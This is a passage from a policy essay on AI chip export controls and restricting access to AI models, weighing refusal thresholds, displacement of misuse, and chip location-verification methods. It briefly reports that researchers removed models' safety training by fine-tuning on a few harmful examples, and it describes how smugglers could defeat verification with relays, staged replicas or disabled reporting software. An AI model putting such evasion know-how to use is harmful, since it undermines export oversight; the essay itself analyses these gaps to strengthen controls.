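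But no refusal works perfectly in practice. The net harm reduction, r, is the share of the expected harm that a restriction removes after evasion and displacement. Suppose 100 malicious users would each do the same amount of harm. After a restriction, 20 get the item anyway, 50 move to a substitute with which they do half as much harm, and 30 give up. The remaining harm equals that of 45 of the original users, so r is 0.55. If the restriction raises harm, for instance by sending users to a supplier who watches them less closely, r is negative.

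Refusal now prevents a loss of only rpL per customer, so the threshold becomes B/(B + rL). The table shows the effect when L is a thousand times B.

| Net harm reduction (r) | Refuse when p is above | Honest customers refused per malicious one at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 500 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 10 |
| 0 | Never | None |

When r is zero, the threshold is 100 per cent and no p can exceed it. When r is negative, honest customers lose their benefit and the harm grows as well, so refusal is wrong at every p. (The fraction is misleading here. With r at −0.1 it gives a small negative threshold, which every p exceeds, because the derivation has divided by a negative number.)

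Honest customers can turn to substitutes too, so B should include only what they lose by switching. If a rival product is nearly as good for everyone, B and r both shrink, and refusal achieves little but also sacrifices little.

The greater difficulty is that nobody has measured p, L or r well for chip buyers or model users, and the result is very sensitive to L. If L is a million times B, a one-in-a-million chance of malice is enough to justify refusal. That rule would also exclude most domestic customers, and no government applies it to them. People who favor refusal must therefore believe either that p is much higher abroad or that the government has other ways to deal with misuse at home. Anderljung and Hazell develop the second idea, arguing that restricting access makes most sense where nobody can effectively limit the damage or punish the culprit afterwards. They think this partly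 explains the chip controls, since the US government can do little about how the Chinese state uses a chip once it has one.

### Silence as bad news

Refusal may also lead those seeking access to reveal information that no inspector could obtain. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who know the quality of their goods and can choose to prove it. If buyers assume the worst about any seller who offers no proof, nearly every seller does better by providing it.

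Suppose that 0, 1, 5 and 20 per cent of the work at four data centres is for a foreign army. A regulator does not know which centre is which, so it first assumes the average, 6.5 per cent, for each. The centre with no military work gains by opening its records. The average for the other three is then about 8.7 per cent, so the centre at 1 per cent also gains by opening its records. The average for the last two is 12.5 per cent, so the centre at 5 per cent does the same. Only the centre at 20 per cent keeps its records closed, which allows the regulator to identify it.

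The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) January 2026 policy on H200-class chips partly follows this logic. BIS reviews an application case by case if the exporter certifies that it meets the conditions, or commits to doing so before export. Otherwise, BIS applies a presumption of denial. The exporter must also list remote users located in, or with ultimate parents in, any of eight countries and territories, including China and Russia.

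But refusing access encourages disclosure only if disclosure can lead to approval. When BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, it expected roughly 100 more licence applications a year because companies would be more likely to apply. That estimate implies that the earlier, stricter policy had discouraged companies from submitting information. The disclosure argument therefore supports refusing customers who offer no proof, but not refusing everyone.

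It also fails for honest parties who cannot prove their claims. Grossman and Milgrom's result holds only if sellers can easily prove their claims and buyers know this. A data centre cannot yet prove what its chips have computed. A Chinese company may be unable to hand over even the records it has, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in the country to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. The Chinese government may also refuse to admit inspectors.

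The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence becomes ambiguous when some silent parties have nothing to disclose. If ten companies stay silent, and six are harmless but legally barred from answering, a regulator that treats silence as guilt is wrong about six. The expected loss might still justify refusing all ten, but refusal won't help the regulator identify the six. It could, however, put pressure on the government that blocks the checks, as it seems to have done in China after BIS set its 60-day deadlines in 2022, though not in Russia.

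### What a leaky barrier is worth

A restriction can be useful even if determined buyers get around it. CNAS argued in 2023 that curbing smuggling would make it more expensive for China to train large-scale AI and keep pace with the United States, even if its laboratories could still obtain enough chips. CNAS also hoped enforcement could limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, when developing a frontier model took thousands or tens of thousands. At 500 a year, a laboratory would need 20 years to collect 10,000 chips, and the first ones would be obsolete long before then.

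The barrier may also strengthen over time. The performance limit on legal exports was fixed, while performance per dollar was doubling roughly every two years. After four years, a buyer restricted to chips at the limit would get about a quarter of the computing power that an unrestricted buyer would get for the same money. CNAS also pointed out that a widening gap increases the incentive to smuggle.

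The limited price evidence suggests that getting around the export controls has not been very expensive. CNAS cited a reported 2024 order for $120 million of smuggled servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip including the rest of the server. A year earlier, CNAS had budgeted $40,000 for a controlled chip bought legally. The comparison is crude, but a well-funded laboratory could pay such a premium. CNAS also cited a September 2024 *Financial Times* article headlined "Nvidia's AI Chips are Cheaper to Rent in China Than US". Rental prices may be a poor guide to the cost of assembling a large cluster of new chips, but low ones suggest that chips were not generally scarce.

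The value of delay depends on how long it lasts and what happens in the meantime. Suppose an army would use a capability for ten years, and a restriction blocks it for the first six months. If the harm is spread evenly over the ten years, r is only 0.05, and the threshold rises to about 2 per cent when L is a thousand times B. But r could be much higher if defenders spend those six months fixing the software the army would have attacked. It could also be higher if the restriction keeps a rival permanently a year behind, because the benefit then recurs every year.

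Supporters think China is too dependent on American chips to get past the barrier quickly. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports, without figures, Representative John Moolenaar's view that China's AI still relies heavily on American technology and illicit purchases. According to CNAS, of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 for which the training hardware was known, only two used Chinese chips. This is good evidence that the Chinese alternatives were weak at the time, and also evidence that Chinese developers kept getting American chips, though some of those purchases were lawful. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports Huang's view that Chinese products can now do much of what Nvidia's do. If he is right, the barrier is worth less than it was in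 2025, but he was also arguing for his company's access to the world's largest semiconductor market.

### Country as a proxy for risk

A government that wants to refuse customers it cannot verify has to decide whom to suspect, and it usually decides by country. This burdens many harmless people. If a country has 10,000 potential buyers and 50 are dangerous, refusing them all means refusing 199 honest buyers for each dangerous one. If the harm from serving a dangerous buyer is a thousand times the benefit of serving an honest one, refusal is still worthwhile when it prevents all of that harm, but not when it prevents less than about 20% of it.

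The proxy probably also becomes less accurate with use. Dangerous buyers have a stronger reason than honest ones to set up a shell company in another country. As they leave the restricted group, the average risk falls in that group and rises among the apparently safe buyers elsewhere.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a version of this objection in 2020, when its rule *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* ended a standing permission to ship certain controlled goods to civilian users in countries of national security concern. BIS accepted that many countries integrate civil and military technology for ordinary economic reasons, but argued that this integration had made it too hard for exporters to tell whether a civilian buyer was really civilian. It relied on export data, published government strategies and enforcement cases in which supposed civilian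 users had diverted goods to armed forces. This is a reasonable case for distrusting the civilian label, but BIS did not publish the share of shipments that were diverted, so it gives no estimate of p. The remedy was also milder than refusal, since BIS only required the government to review each transaction first.

A stronger reply is that a provider's country matters because the state can make demands of even an honest company. A Chinese cloud provider with no military customers today may have to serve the army later if the government insists. On this view, nationality is a fairly direct measure of the risk, whatever the provider intends.

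This reply undercuts the disclosure argument. A company that can prove who its customers are still cannot prove that its government will never commandeer its chips. Anyone who takes the reply seriously should therefore refuse a Chinese hospital even if its records are perfect. Letting the hospital qualify for chips by opening its records means accepting that a buyer's country is not decisive. BIS has leaned toward each view in different policies. In 2022 it reserved case-by-case review of chipmaking equipment for factories in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries. Its January 2026 policy offers the same kind of review to Chinese buyers of H200-class chips.

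## The case that restriction moves risk instead of removing it

A supplier that blocks a whole country cannot control which of the refused users return by another route. Someone who wanted help with a school essay will probably give up or use another product. An intelligence agency has money, staff and patience, and may need only one working account. The users a supplier most wants to stop are often the ones who try hardest to get in, and skeptics of restrictions usually begin with this difference in effort.

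### Who remains after a block

Suppose a provider blocks a country where it has 1,000 users, 20 of them malicious. The block stops 90 per cent of the honest users and 30 per cent of the malicious ones, leaving 98 honest users and 14 malicious ones. The malicious share has risen from 2 to 12.5 per cent, even though there are six fewer malicious users.

Supporters of the block can point to the fall in the number of malicious users, which is a better guide to total harm than the rise in their share that opponents can cite. The share rises because malicious users are seven times as likely as honest ones to get through (70 per cent against 10 per cent), which multiplies the odds that a user with access is malicious by seven, from 1:49 to 1:7.

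Users usually get round a block by appearing to be somewhere else. If all 112 users from the blocked country appear to be in Singapore, among 10,000 honest customers there, about 0.14 per cent of the apparent Singaporeans are malicious. The users from the blocked country are now a riskier group, which would help an investigator who could find them, but the provider has no easy way to pick them out.

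If the provider could identify the users who got around its first block, it might be tempted to block them again, since refusal looks more attractive as the malicious share rises. A second block as effective as the first would leave about ten honest users and ten malicious ones. Together, the two blocks would have cut off 99 per cent of the honest users and half of the malicious ones.

### When total harm rises

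The selection example does not establish that blocking does more harm than good. For that, the malicious users have to do more damage after the block than before it. Let e be the share of malicious users who evade the restriction. Let h_m be the harm each does on the monitored service, h_e the harm each does when evading, and h_s the average harm done by those who are shut out, counting a user who finds a substitute at whatever harm the substitute allows and a user who gives up as zero. Total harm from malicious users then rises when

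e·h_e + (1 − e)·h_s > h_m.

Dividing the left side by h_m and subtracting the result from 1 gives the net harm reduction, r.

In the example above, e is 0.7. If h_m is 1 and a user who is shut out does half as much harm, h_s is 0.5. If evading users do 30 per cent more harm than before, h_e is 1.3, the left side is 0.91 + 0.15 = 1.06, and r is −0.06. If they do only 10 per cent more, h_e is 1.1, the left side is 0.92, and r is 0.08. These values are illustrative, and with them r turns negative when h_e passes about 1.21. Telling an h_e of 1.1 from one of 1.3 would take very good data, and no provider has published data close to that standard.

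The left side is a weighted average of h_e and h_s, so it can exceed h_m only if at least one of them does. Anyone who claims that a restriction backfires must therefore explain why malicious users become more dangerous under it. The usual explanation is that supervision is partly lost if the same people get access through a reseller, and completely lost if they run an open-weights model on their own machines.

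Other factors could make h_e lower than h_m. Evasion costs money and takes time, an account may disappear in the middle of an operation, and a user who fears discovery may attempt less. Whether these factors outweigh those that raise h_e depends largely on how much the supervision was achieving. A provider that was catching hardly any malicious users loses little if restriction drives them out of its sight. The argument should therefore be strongest for closely monitored hosted models and much weaker for chips, whose seller sees almost nothing after delivery.

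Better enforcement reduces harm in some of these cases and increases it in others. With h_e at 1.3 and h_s at 0.5, the restriction raises harm only if more than 62.5 per cent of malicious users evade it, so a government could make the restriction reduce harm by catching enough of them. But if the substitute is unmonitored and nearly as capable, h_s might be 1.2 while h_e is 1. The left side is then 1.06 at an evasion rate of 70 per cent, and it rises to 1.16 if enforcement cuts evasion to 20 per cent, because more users have moved to the more dangerous product.

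The condition also leaves out honest users, some of whom prevent harm. In the more favourable case, where h_e is 1.1, the block reduces the harm from malicious users from 20 units to 18.4, but it also shuts out 882 honest users. If those users would have prevented an average of 0.002 units of harm each by using the service, losing their contribution would cancel the reduction. Most people don't use a chatbot to prevent harm, but someone who maintains widely used software might prevent a great deal.

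### Whom a restriction delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this last problem for a developer that already has a powerful dual-use AI system and must decide whether to release its weights. While the developer withholds them, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders both look for an adequate substitute. They may steal the weights, train an imitation on the system's answers, buy access through an intermediary, develop their own system or wait for a foreign release.

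Each group's waiting time follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of success in the next month is the same however long the group has already waited. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. When a group has several independent routes, their rates add. Commey sets the rate at 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. These rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate the case in which adversaries have better routes.

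Commey then adds up the time each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate of ρ, a group that must find a substitute gets λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted access it would have had from immediate release. This fraction rises with λ, so Commey's first proposition is that withholding gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries substitute faster.

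The proposition gives the direction of the advantage but little information about its size. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 73 per cent of full access and defenders 67 per cent. Because the waiting times are random, defenders would still find a substitute first about 42 per cent of the time. The six-point gap is much smaller than it would be if the restriction disarmed only the defenders, though it would grow if the two sides' rates of finding substitutes were further apart.

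In a second result, adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of having found a substitute after one year of withholding, and defenders have a 50 per cent chance. Immediate release would raise both figures to 100 per cent, which helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both sides. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds slightly more to attack than to defence because the model is five times as useful to adversaries.

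Opportunistic attackers are the bigger problem for anyone using the model to argue for openness. They have neither the skill to steal weights nor the money to hire someone who can, and their chance of finding a substitute is close to zero. Release raises their chance of access to 100 per cent. Of the three groups, they gain the most access from release and would be the easiest to keep out.

Commey compares four policies. Welfare in the table is in arbitrary units, and closer to zero is better. The last column comes from 2,048 combinations of 13 uncertain inputs.

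| Policy | Who gets the model | Welfare at the baseline values | Combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Users whom the developer serves or approves | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders now, everyone later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Anyone, with safeguards that experts can remove | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Anyone | −1.955 | 6.8% |

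At the baseline values, giving defenders an early copy does slightly better than releasing the weights immediately with safeguards. Permanent control does worse than both, and release with minimal restrictions does worst. The head start lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey cautions against reading that length as a recommendation. The value of a head start also depends on how quickly defenders use it. If they need two years on average to deploy protection and adversaries need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, and even an unlimited one would succeed only one time in nine.

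The percentages in the last column depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones. How the percentage changes with each input is more informative. The share of combinations that favour controlled access falls from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for adversary substitution. It rises from 2.5 to 38.2 per cent between the lowest and highest quarters for opportunistic misuse. Over these ranges, how quickly a rival state can find a substitute therefore matters less than how much damage amateurs would do.

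Commey warns that neither proposition implies that release is preferable. The ranking can reverse because of opportunistic misuse, the loss of any ability to recall the weights, the friction that safeguards cause for legitimate users, or a lack of defenders able to use what they receive. No one has measured the main inputs, including both substitution rates.

The model gives a clearer result when a rival state already has an equivalent capability. Withholding access then has no effect on that state and may leave defenders worse off. Safeguarded release is better than control if the yearly gain to defenders and other users, minus the yearly harm from extra opportunistic misuse, exceeds the discount rate times the one-time loss from irreversibility. With Commey's baseline loss of 0.38, the yearly net gain would have to exceed about 0.13. A government that accepts this could still choose control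 out of concern about criminals, but could not justify it by pointing to the rival state.

The model needs care when applied to country blocks or chip controls. Commey's defenders are everyone without privileged access, whereas a country block leaves defenders elsewhere with the service. Chips differ too, because each one has to be manufactured and a seller cannot release them to everybody at once. Commey argues that by restricting chips the United States may delay later substitutes, but that a Chinese laboratory can still release any model it has finished training. Chip controls could therefore lower the substitution rate for future models, but not for existing ones.

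### The displacement argument and its evidence

Commey asks who gets a substitute first, while Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is more concerned with where people go to find one. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open-weights models without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to unapproved tools through informal channels, countries without their own computing will depend more heavily on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Activity that can now be partly audited would then move to places where hardly anyone can audit it.

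The argument rests on an unequal distribution of hardware. According to a count cited by Gomes, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors used for AI. Most governments cannot train an advanced model. They can either download someone else's model and adapt it on ordinary servers or send their data to a foreign provider. If a restriction prevents a health ministry from downloading a model, the ministry still wants the technology and looks for another supplier, which may be less careful.

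Gomes also doubts that restricting weights addresses the main technical weakness. Researchers have removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on as few as ten harmful examples, for under 20 US cents. They did this through a commercial service as well as with downloaded weights, so closed models share the weakness. However, the provider of a closed model can inspect the examples that customers upload and cancel their access, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy.

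Gomes offers three kinds of evidence that restriction moves risk elsewhere: prosecutions for chip smuggling, the growth of the model-sharing site Hugging Face to more than two million public models, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders. In the survey, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

None of this evidence shows how much harm the same people did before and after a restriction, which one would need to know to support the claim that restriction leaves total risk no lower. Gomes has no such figures. Smuggling is evasion, since the buyer ends up with the restricted chip. The number of public models would probably have grown without any restrictions, because models became cheaper to make and adapt. The survey comes closest because it shows people getting around bans, but those bans were employers' rules, and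 the employees were presumably mostly trying to get their work done. The survey also mixes suspicion with evidence.

Gomes also states the claim more strongly in some parts of the paper than in others. In the conclusion, Gomes writes that closing access to open-weights models displaces the security problem rather than resolving it. In an earlier passage on objections, Gomes says only that the gains from containment "may be offset" and accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. The weaker version is quite plausible. It amounts to saying that r is below 1 and might be negative, which few supporters of restriction would dispute.

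A related argument is that restriction can also drive harmless customers to other suppliers because they no longer trust the original one. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) interpreted three releases from China, Brazil and Japan in the following days as responses. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model the day after the order, which is too soon to have trained an advanced model, so the order can at most have affected when Z.ai released the model and how it advertised it. The timing of the announcements also doesn't show whether customers switched suppliers and stayed with the new ones.

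### Checking one group more than another

Economists and legal scholars faced a version of this problem in the debate over racial profiling. Suppose that police can search only a limited number of people, and that one group offends more than another. Searching that group more often might increase crime even if it catches more offenders, because searches also deter people, and the two groups may respond differently to the threat of a search.

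In *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing*, Persico (2002) modelled two groups whose members decide whether to commit crimes based on what they could earn legally and how likely the police are to check them. He derived the exact conditions under which making the police treat the groups more equally reduces total crime. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt similarly argues that profiling a group whose offending responds less to policing will probably increase crime overall (quoted in Moskos's review of Harcourt's book).

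The same thing could happen to an AI provider. Suppose it has 1,000 customers in a suspected country, of whom 60 abuse the service, and 9,000 elsewhere, of whom 180 do. It moves most of its investigators to the suspected country. The number of abusers there falls only from 60 to 50, because most of them work for a state that pays them whatever the risk. Elsewhere, another 18 people start abusing the service because supervision is weaker, which raises the number to 198. The total number of abusers rises from 240 to 248, even though the provider was right that customers in the suspected country were three times as likely to be abusers.

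The provider might not notice, because its investigators now work where abusers are most common and may well catch more of them per hour. Shalizi, reviewing the same book, observes that searches can become much more successful while crime rises just as dramatically. This can happen without planning or coordination, as long as individuals in the larger group respond to their lower risk of being caught.

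It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Harcourt acknowledges in *Against Prediction* that data on police searches do not measure how much each group offends or how strongly it responds to policing. Moskos finds the argument more convincing in theory than in practice.

The result also concerns how to divide a limited number of checks, so it applies better to inspections than to refusals. BIS can make only so many end-use checks a year, and each one it adds in Malaysia means one fewer somewhere else. But a provider can block a country with a few lines of code, without reassigning any investigators.

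### Adversaries who learn the rule

Harcourt argues that people respond to how closely their group is watched. A more deliberate adversary can find out whom a screening system trusts and send that person. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) studied a computer system that chose some American airline passengers for closer searches using a secret profile. They argued that a terrorist group could learn which of its members the system ignored, and that searches based on the profile would then catch fewer attackers than the same number of random searches. The difference was only a few percentage points and depended on detection rates they had assumed.

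Export control rules are easier for an adversary to evade because governments publish them. A smuggler can read the headquarters rule and go to a firm it does not cover. BIS can reduce this problem by keeping its red flags broad and its inspections unpredictable, but it has to tell companies about the licence requirements they must obey.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006) replied to Chakrabarti and Strauss in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, objecting that the argument assumes an almost unlimited supply of unconnected recruits and attackers whom nothing deters. In their example, a lone attacker will go ahead only with at least a 25 per cent chance of success. Ordinary screening stops the attacker 20 per cent of the time and a closer search 85 per cent of the time, and the system has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the attacker for the closer search.

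The system has a 60 per cent chance of singling out an attacker. An attack then succeeds 15 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if the attacker is not singled out. An attacker who makes no trial trip therefore succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 41 per cent. An attacker who makes a harmless trial trip first learns whether the system has singled them out, and gives up if it has. The attack goes ahead only in the other 40 per cent of cases, so the trial lowers the overall chance of success to 0.4 × 0.80, or 32 per cent.

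This reply is probably stronger for chips than for accounts, because deterrence depends on failed attempts having consequences, and many online refusals have almost none. A smuggler who tests a route may lose a shipment worth millions of dollars, attract an investigation and decide to stop. Someone who fails to open an account with an AI provider loses a few minutes and can try again with different details.

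The two pairs of authors agree that a small improvement in the screening everyone receives is worth more than an equal improvement in picking out suspects. In their example, Martonosi and Barnett calculate that making both kinds of screening ten points more effective stops another 10 per cent of attackers, while making the system ten points better at choosing the right people stops another 6.5 per cent. For a hosted model, this favours better monitoring of all customers over a more accurate guess about which countries the dangerous ones come from, but a chip seller has no comparable option.

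### What happened when police blocked crime

Criminologists have tested displacement more thoroughly than anyone in AI policy. Critics used to say that if a city put better locks on one street, burglars would move to the next. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluations contained more than 570 observations of whether crime had moved.

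*The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports displacement in 26 per cent of these observations. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places or categories that the project had not targeted. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, displacement to nearby areas was on average smaller than the project's reduction in crime. A later review of policing focused on particular places, by Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), also found that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that benefits were more likely to spread.

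These findings are evidence that displacement is not inevitable. Many offenders know only a few methods and places, and learning new ones may be more trouble than the crime is worth. The closest parallel to customer checks comes from Sweden, where new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud and researchers found no sign that offenders moved to other crimes. A person who uses a chatbot for petty fraud might similarly stop if doing so became inconvenient.

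Most of the good news in the overall figures concerns geography. When researchers looked at nearby areas, benefits had spread in 37 per cent of observations and crime had moved in 23 per cent. For the other kinds of change taken together (a new target, method, time or type of offence), displacement was more common, appearing in 84 of 300 observations (28 per cent), while benefits spread in 52 (17 per cent). This second result is more relevant to AI, because switching to another model or chip resembles a new method more than a move to the next street.

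The percentages also show how often researchers saw signs of displacement, not how much crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and the numbers are best treated as a general guide. Researchers may miss displacement when offenders move to a place that supplies no data or take up a crime that victims rarely report. They may similarly miss someone who leaves a monitored AI service for a private copy of an open-weights model.

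Police projects mostly dealt with opportunists. According to the guide, career criminals are more likely to carry on and more willing to learn new skills, which makes the selection problem worse. Suppose that, of the 20 malicious users in the earlier example, the 14 who evade the block are professionals who each do five units of harm, and the six who stop are amateurs who each do one. Before the block, they do 76 units in total. Suppose also that the criminologists are right about the amateurs, who all give up and do no harm elsewhere. If the professionals do 10 per cent more harm because the provider can no longer watch them, the total rises to 77. If all 20 users were equally dangerous, the same assumptions would cut total harm by 23 per cent.

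## The case for access on proof

Advocates of a third view want to reduce the supplier's ignorance, which both sides of the argument so far have mostly taken as fixed. They would base each customer's level of access on how well it can prove who it is, where its chips are or what it uses them for, and would reward companies that make such proof cheaper.

The provider in the earlier example has 1,000 users, 20 of them malicious. If each malicious user does 100 times as much harm as an honest user gains, serving everyone produces 980 units of benefit and 2,000 of harm, so refusing everyone is better. Now suppose the provider introduces a check that 95 per cent of honest users and 30 per cent of malicious ones can pass. It then serves 931 honest users and six malicious ones, for a net benefit of 331 units. The check is better than refusing everyone as long as fewer than about 47 per cent of malicious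 users can pass it. That threshold is higher if refused users would do some of their harm elsewhere anyway.

### Ten ways to check on chips

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten mechanisms that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year. They rate each against state-linked buyers with large resources, firms that buy through shell companies, and brokers set up to supply banned destinations. A high rating means all three would find it difficult to evade. A medium rating means a sophisticated adversary could get around it, and a low rating means a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. The ratings are based on the authors' judgement, not on tests.

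| Question | Mechanism | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tracing a sample of chips through export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| Location | On-site inspections | High | Invasive |
| Location | Remote inspection through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Location | Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
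| Location | Random requests to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location | Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | High | Not invasive |
| User | Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| User | Audits of exporters' KYC checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Use | Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | Not invasive |
| Use | Audits of computing supplied to each customer | Medium | Relatively invasive |

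All three high ratings are for location checks, but remote access has made a chip's location a poorer guide to who benefits from it. A Malaysian data centre that rents its chips to a Chinese laboratory could pass all six location checks.

Even the highly rated checks have weaknesses. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers in place of servers already shipped to China, and that one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of the people they meet, test whether the equipment runs and examine the labels for tampering.

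Under a return request, BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This would add little to normal maintenance. In one American fleet of 1,056 chips, operators already replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. But a smuggler could fly a chip from southern China to Singapore in about four hours and post it from there, so the method's high rating seems generous. The proposal would require a recognised courier, but this helps only if the courier carries the chip for the whole journey.

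Cameras and remote walkthroughs cost less than site visits, but someone could replace the live feed with synthetic video. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

The enhanced customer checks go beyond the exporter's existing legal duty to respond to red flags. In high-risk cases, the exporter would collect the names of the customer's owners, directors and major shareholders and run them through software that searches corporate filings for links to listed companies. The software can find only links that appear in its data, and it screens a customer once, before the sale. A separate audit would confirm that exporters had done these checks.

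For the first of the two checks on use, an auditor can compare what a customer declares with its public business records and ask, for example, why a small biology laboratory needs so much computing. A front company with a plausible line of business would pass this check. The second check uses a cloud provider's logs and bills to calculate the total number of operations each customer has run, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the seconds of activity.

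When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, the EAR did not directly regulate cloud access, so they described these audits as preparation for future limits. The November rule has since made the audits more relevant, but it counts how much computing capacity a customer can use, not how much it uses. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s and leaves them idle still holds about 15.8 million TPP, well over the threshold. An audit for this rule would have to examine contracts and allocations as well as activity.

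### How a delay limits a distance

Timing a chip's replies is the cheapest of the highly rated mechanisms, and it needs no on-site inspector. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the landmark times the round trip. The signature identifies the chip, and because the message is new, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

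No signal can outrun light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no further from the landmark than

300 × t/2 = 150t kilometres.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the limit for an ordinary connection is nearer 100t. Any time the chip spends on the signature means the true distance is shorter than the limit.

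If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, and probably within 400. It cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, or about 20 through fibre. A reply after 50 milliseconds establishes very little, because the chip could be in China or across the road on a congested network.

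Chips in their declared locations sometimes reply slowly, so the verifier has to allow for delay, and an attacker can exploit this allowance. If the Singapore landmark accepts any reply that takes under 25 milliseconds, a smuggler could put a relay in Singapore, connect it by private fibre to a chip in Hainan, and return the chip's genuine signature just in time. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) calculates that each millisecond of slack hides about 100 kilometres of fibre.

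Their own design would put a 5G radio inside the chip's package and a licensed base station at every approved site. In simulations, it cut the timing slack from about 39 milliseconds on ordinary 5G to 2.6, which reduces the length of fibre that could be hidden from roughly 3,900 kilometres to 260. Nobody has built it, and most data centres use wired connections, whose delays may be steadier than those of a mobile network. For chips already on sale, the practical remedy is placing many landmarks close to the data centres that need checking, which permits a stricter time limit. An attacker who takes control of a landmark can still falsify the measurements.

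Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The method cannot detect a diversion in transit, because a chip cannot respond while it is packed in a crate.

Nvidia has begun to require something similar. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) judges location from communication delays and other server data. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts or what will happen to companies that decline. Only Nvidia's two newest chip families support the signed reports the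 software relies on. Voltgrid News also relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that locating chips by communication delays is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

Reporting software also depends on the operator's cooperation because, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, the operator installs it and can disable or remove it. Making the software a condition of purchase gives Nvidia a reason to investigate when reports stop, but the company has not said whether it will.

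### Export auditors

BIS has few inspectors. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald and Onni Aarne propose having importers of certain goods hire private auditors to look for diversion. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalise those who failed to carry them out. It could make an audit a condition of a licence, or exempt buyers who hired an auditor from needing one.

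Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of what the chips cost. BIS would need a team of six to 14 people to run the programme.

Such an estimate assumes that staged displays do not fool auditors. Suppose the million chips are spread evenly over 140 sites and auditors choose sites at random. In six months they would make 420 visits, an average of three per site, and by chance would never visit about 5 per cent of sites. If staged displays fooled them half the time, the share of sites that escaped detection would rise to about 22 per cent. The estimate also assumes that auditors visit large sites more often. This makes them likely to find a randomly chosen chip, which is probably in a large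 site, but a smuggler can choose a small site that they visit less often.

Because the importer pays the auditor, a lenient auditor might attract more business. Aarne and Grunewald rely on BIS's power to impose penalties to prevent leniency. That should work best if BIS repeats some inspections itself, since it may otherwise have trouble identifying lenient auditors.

### Better terms for chips that can report their location

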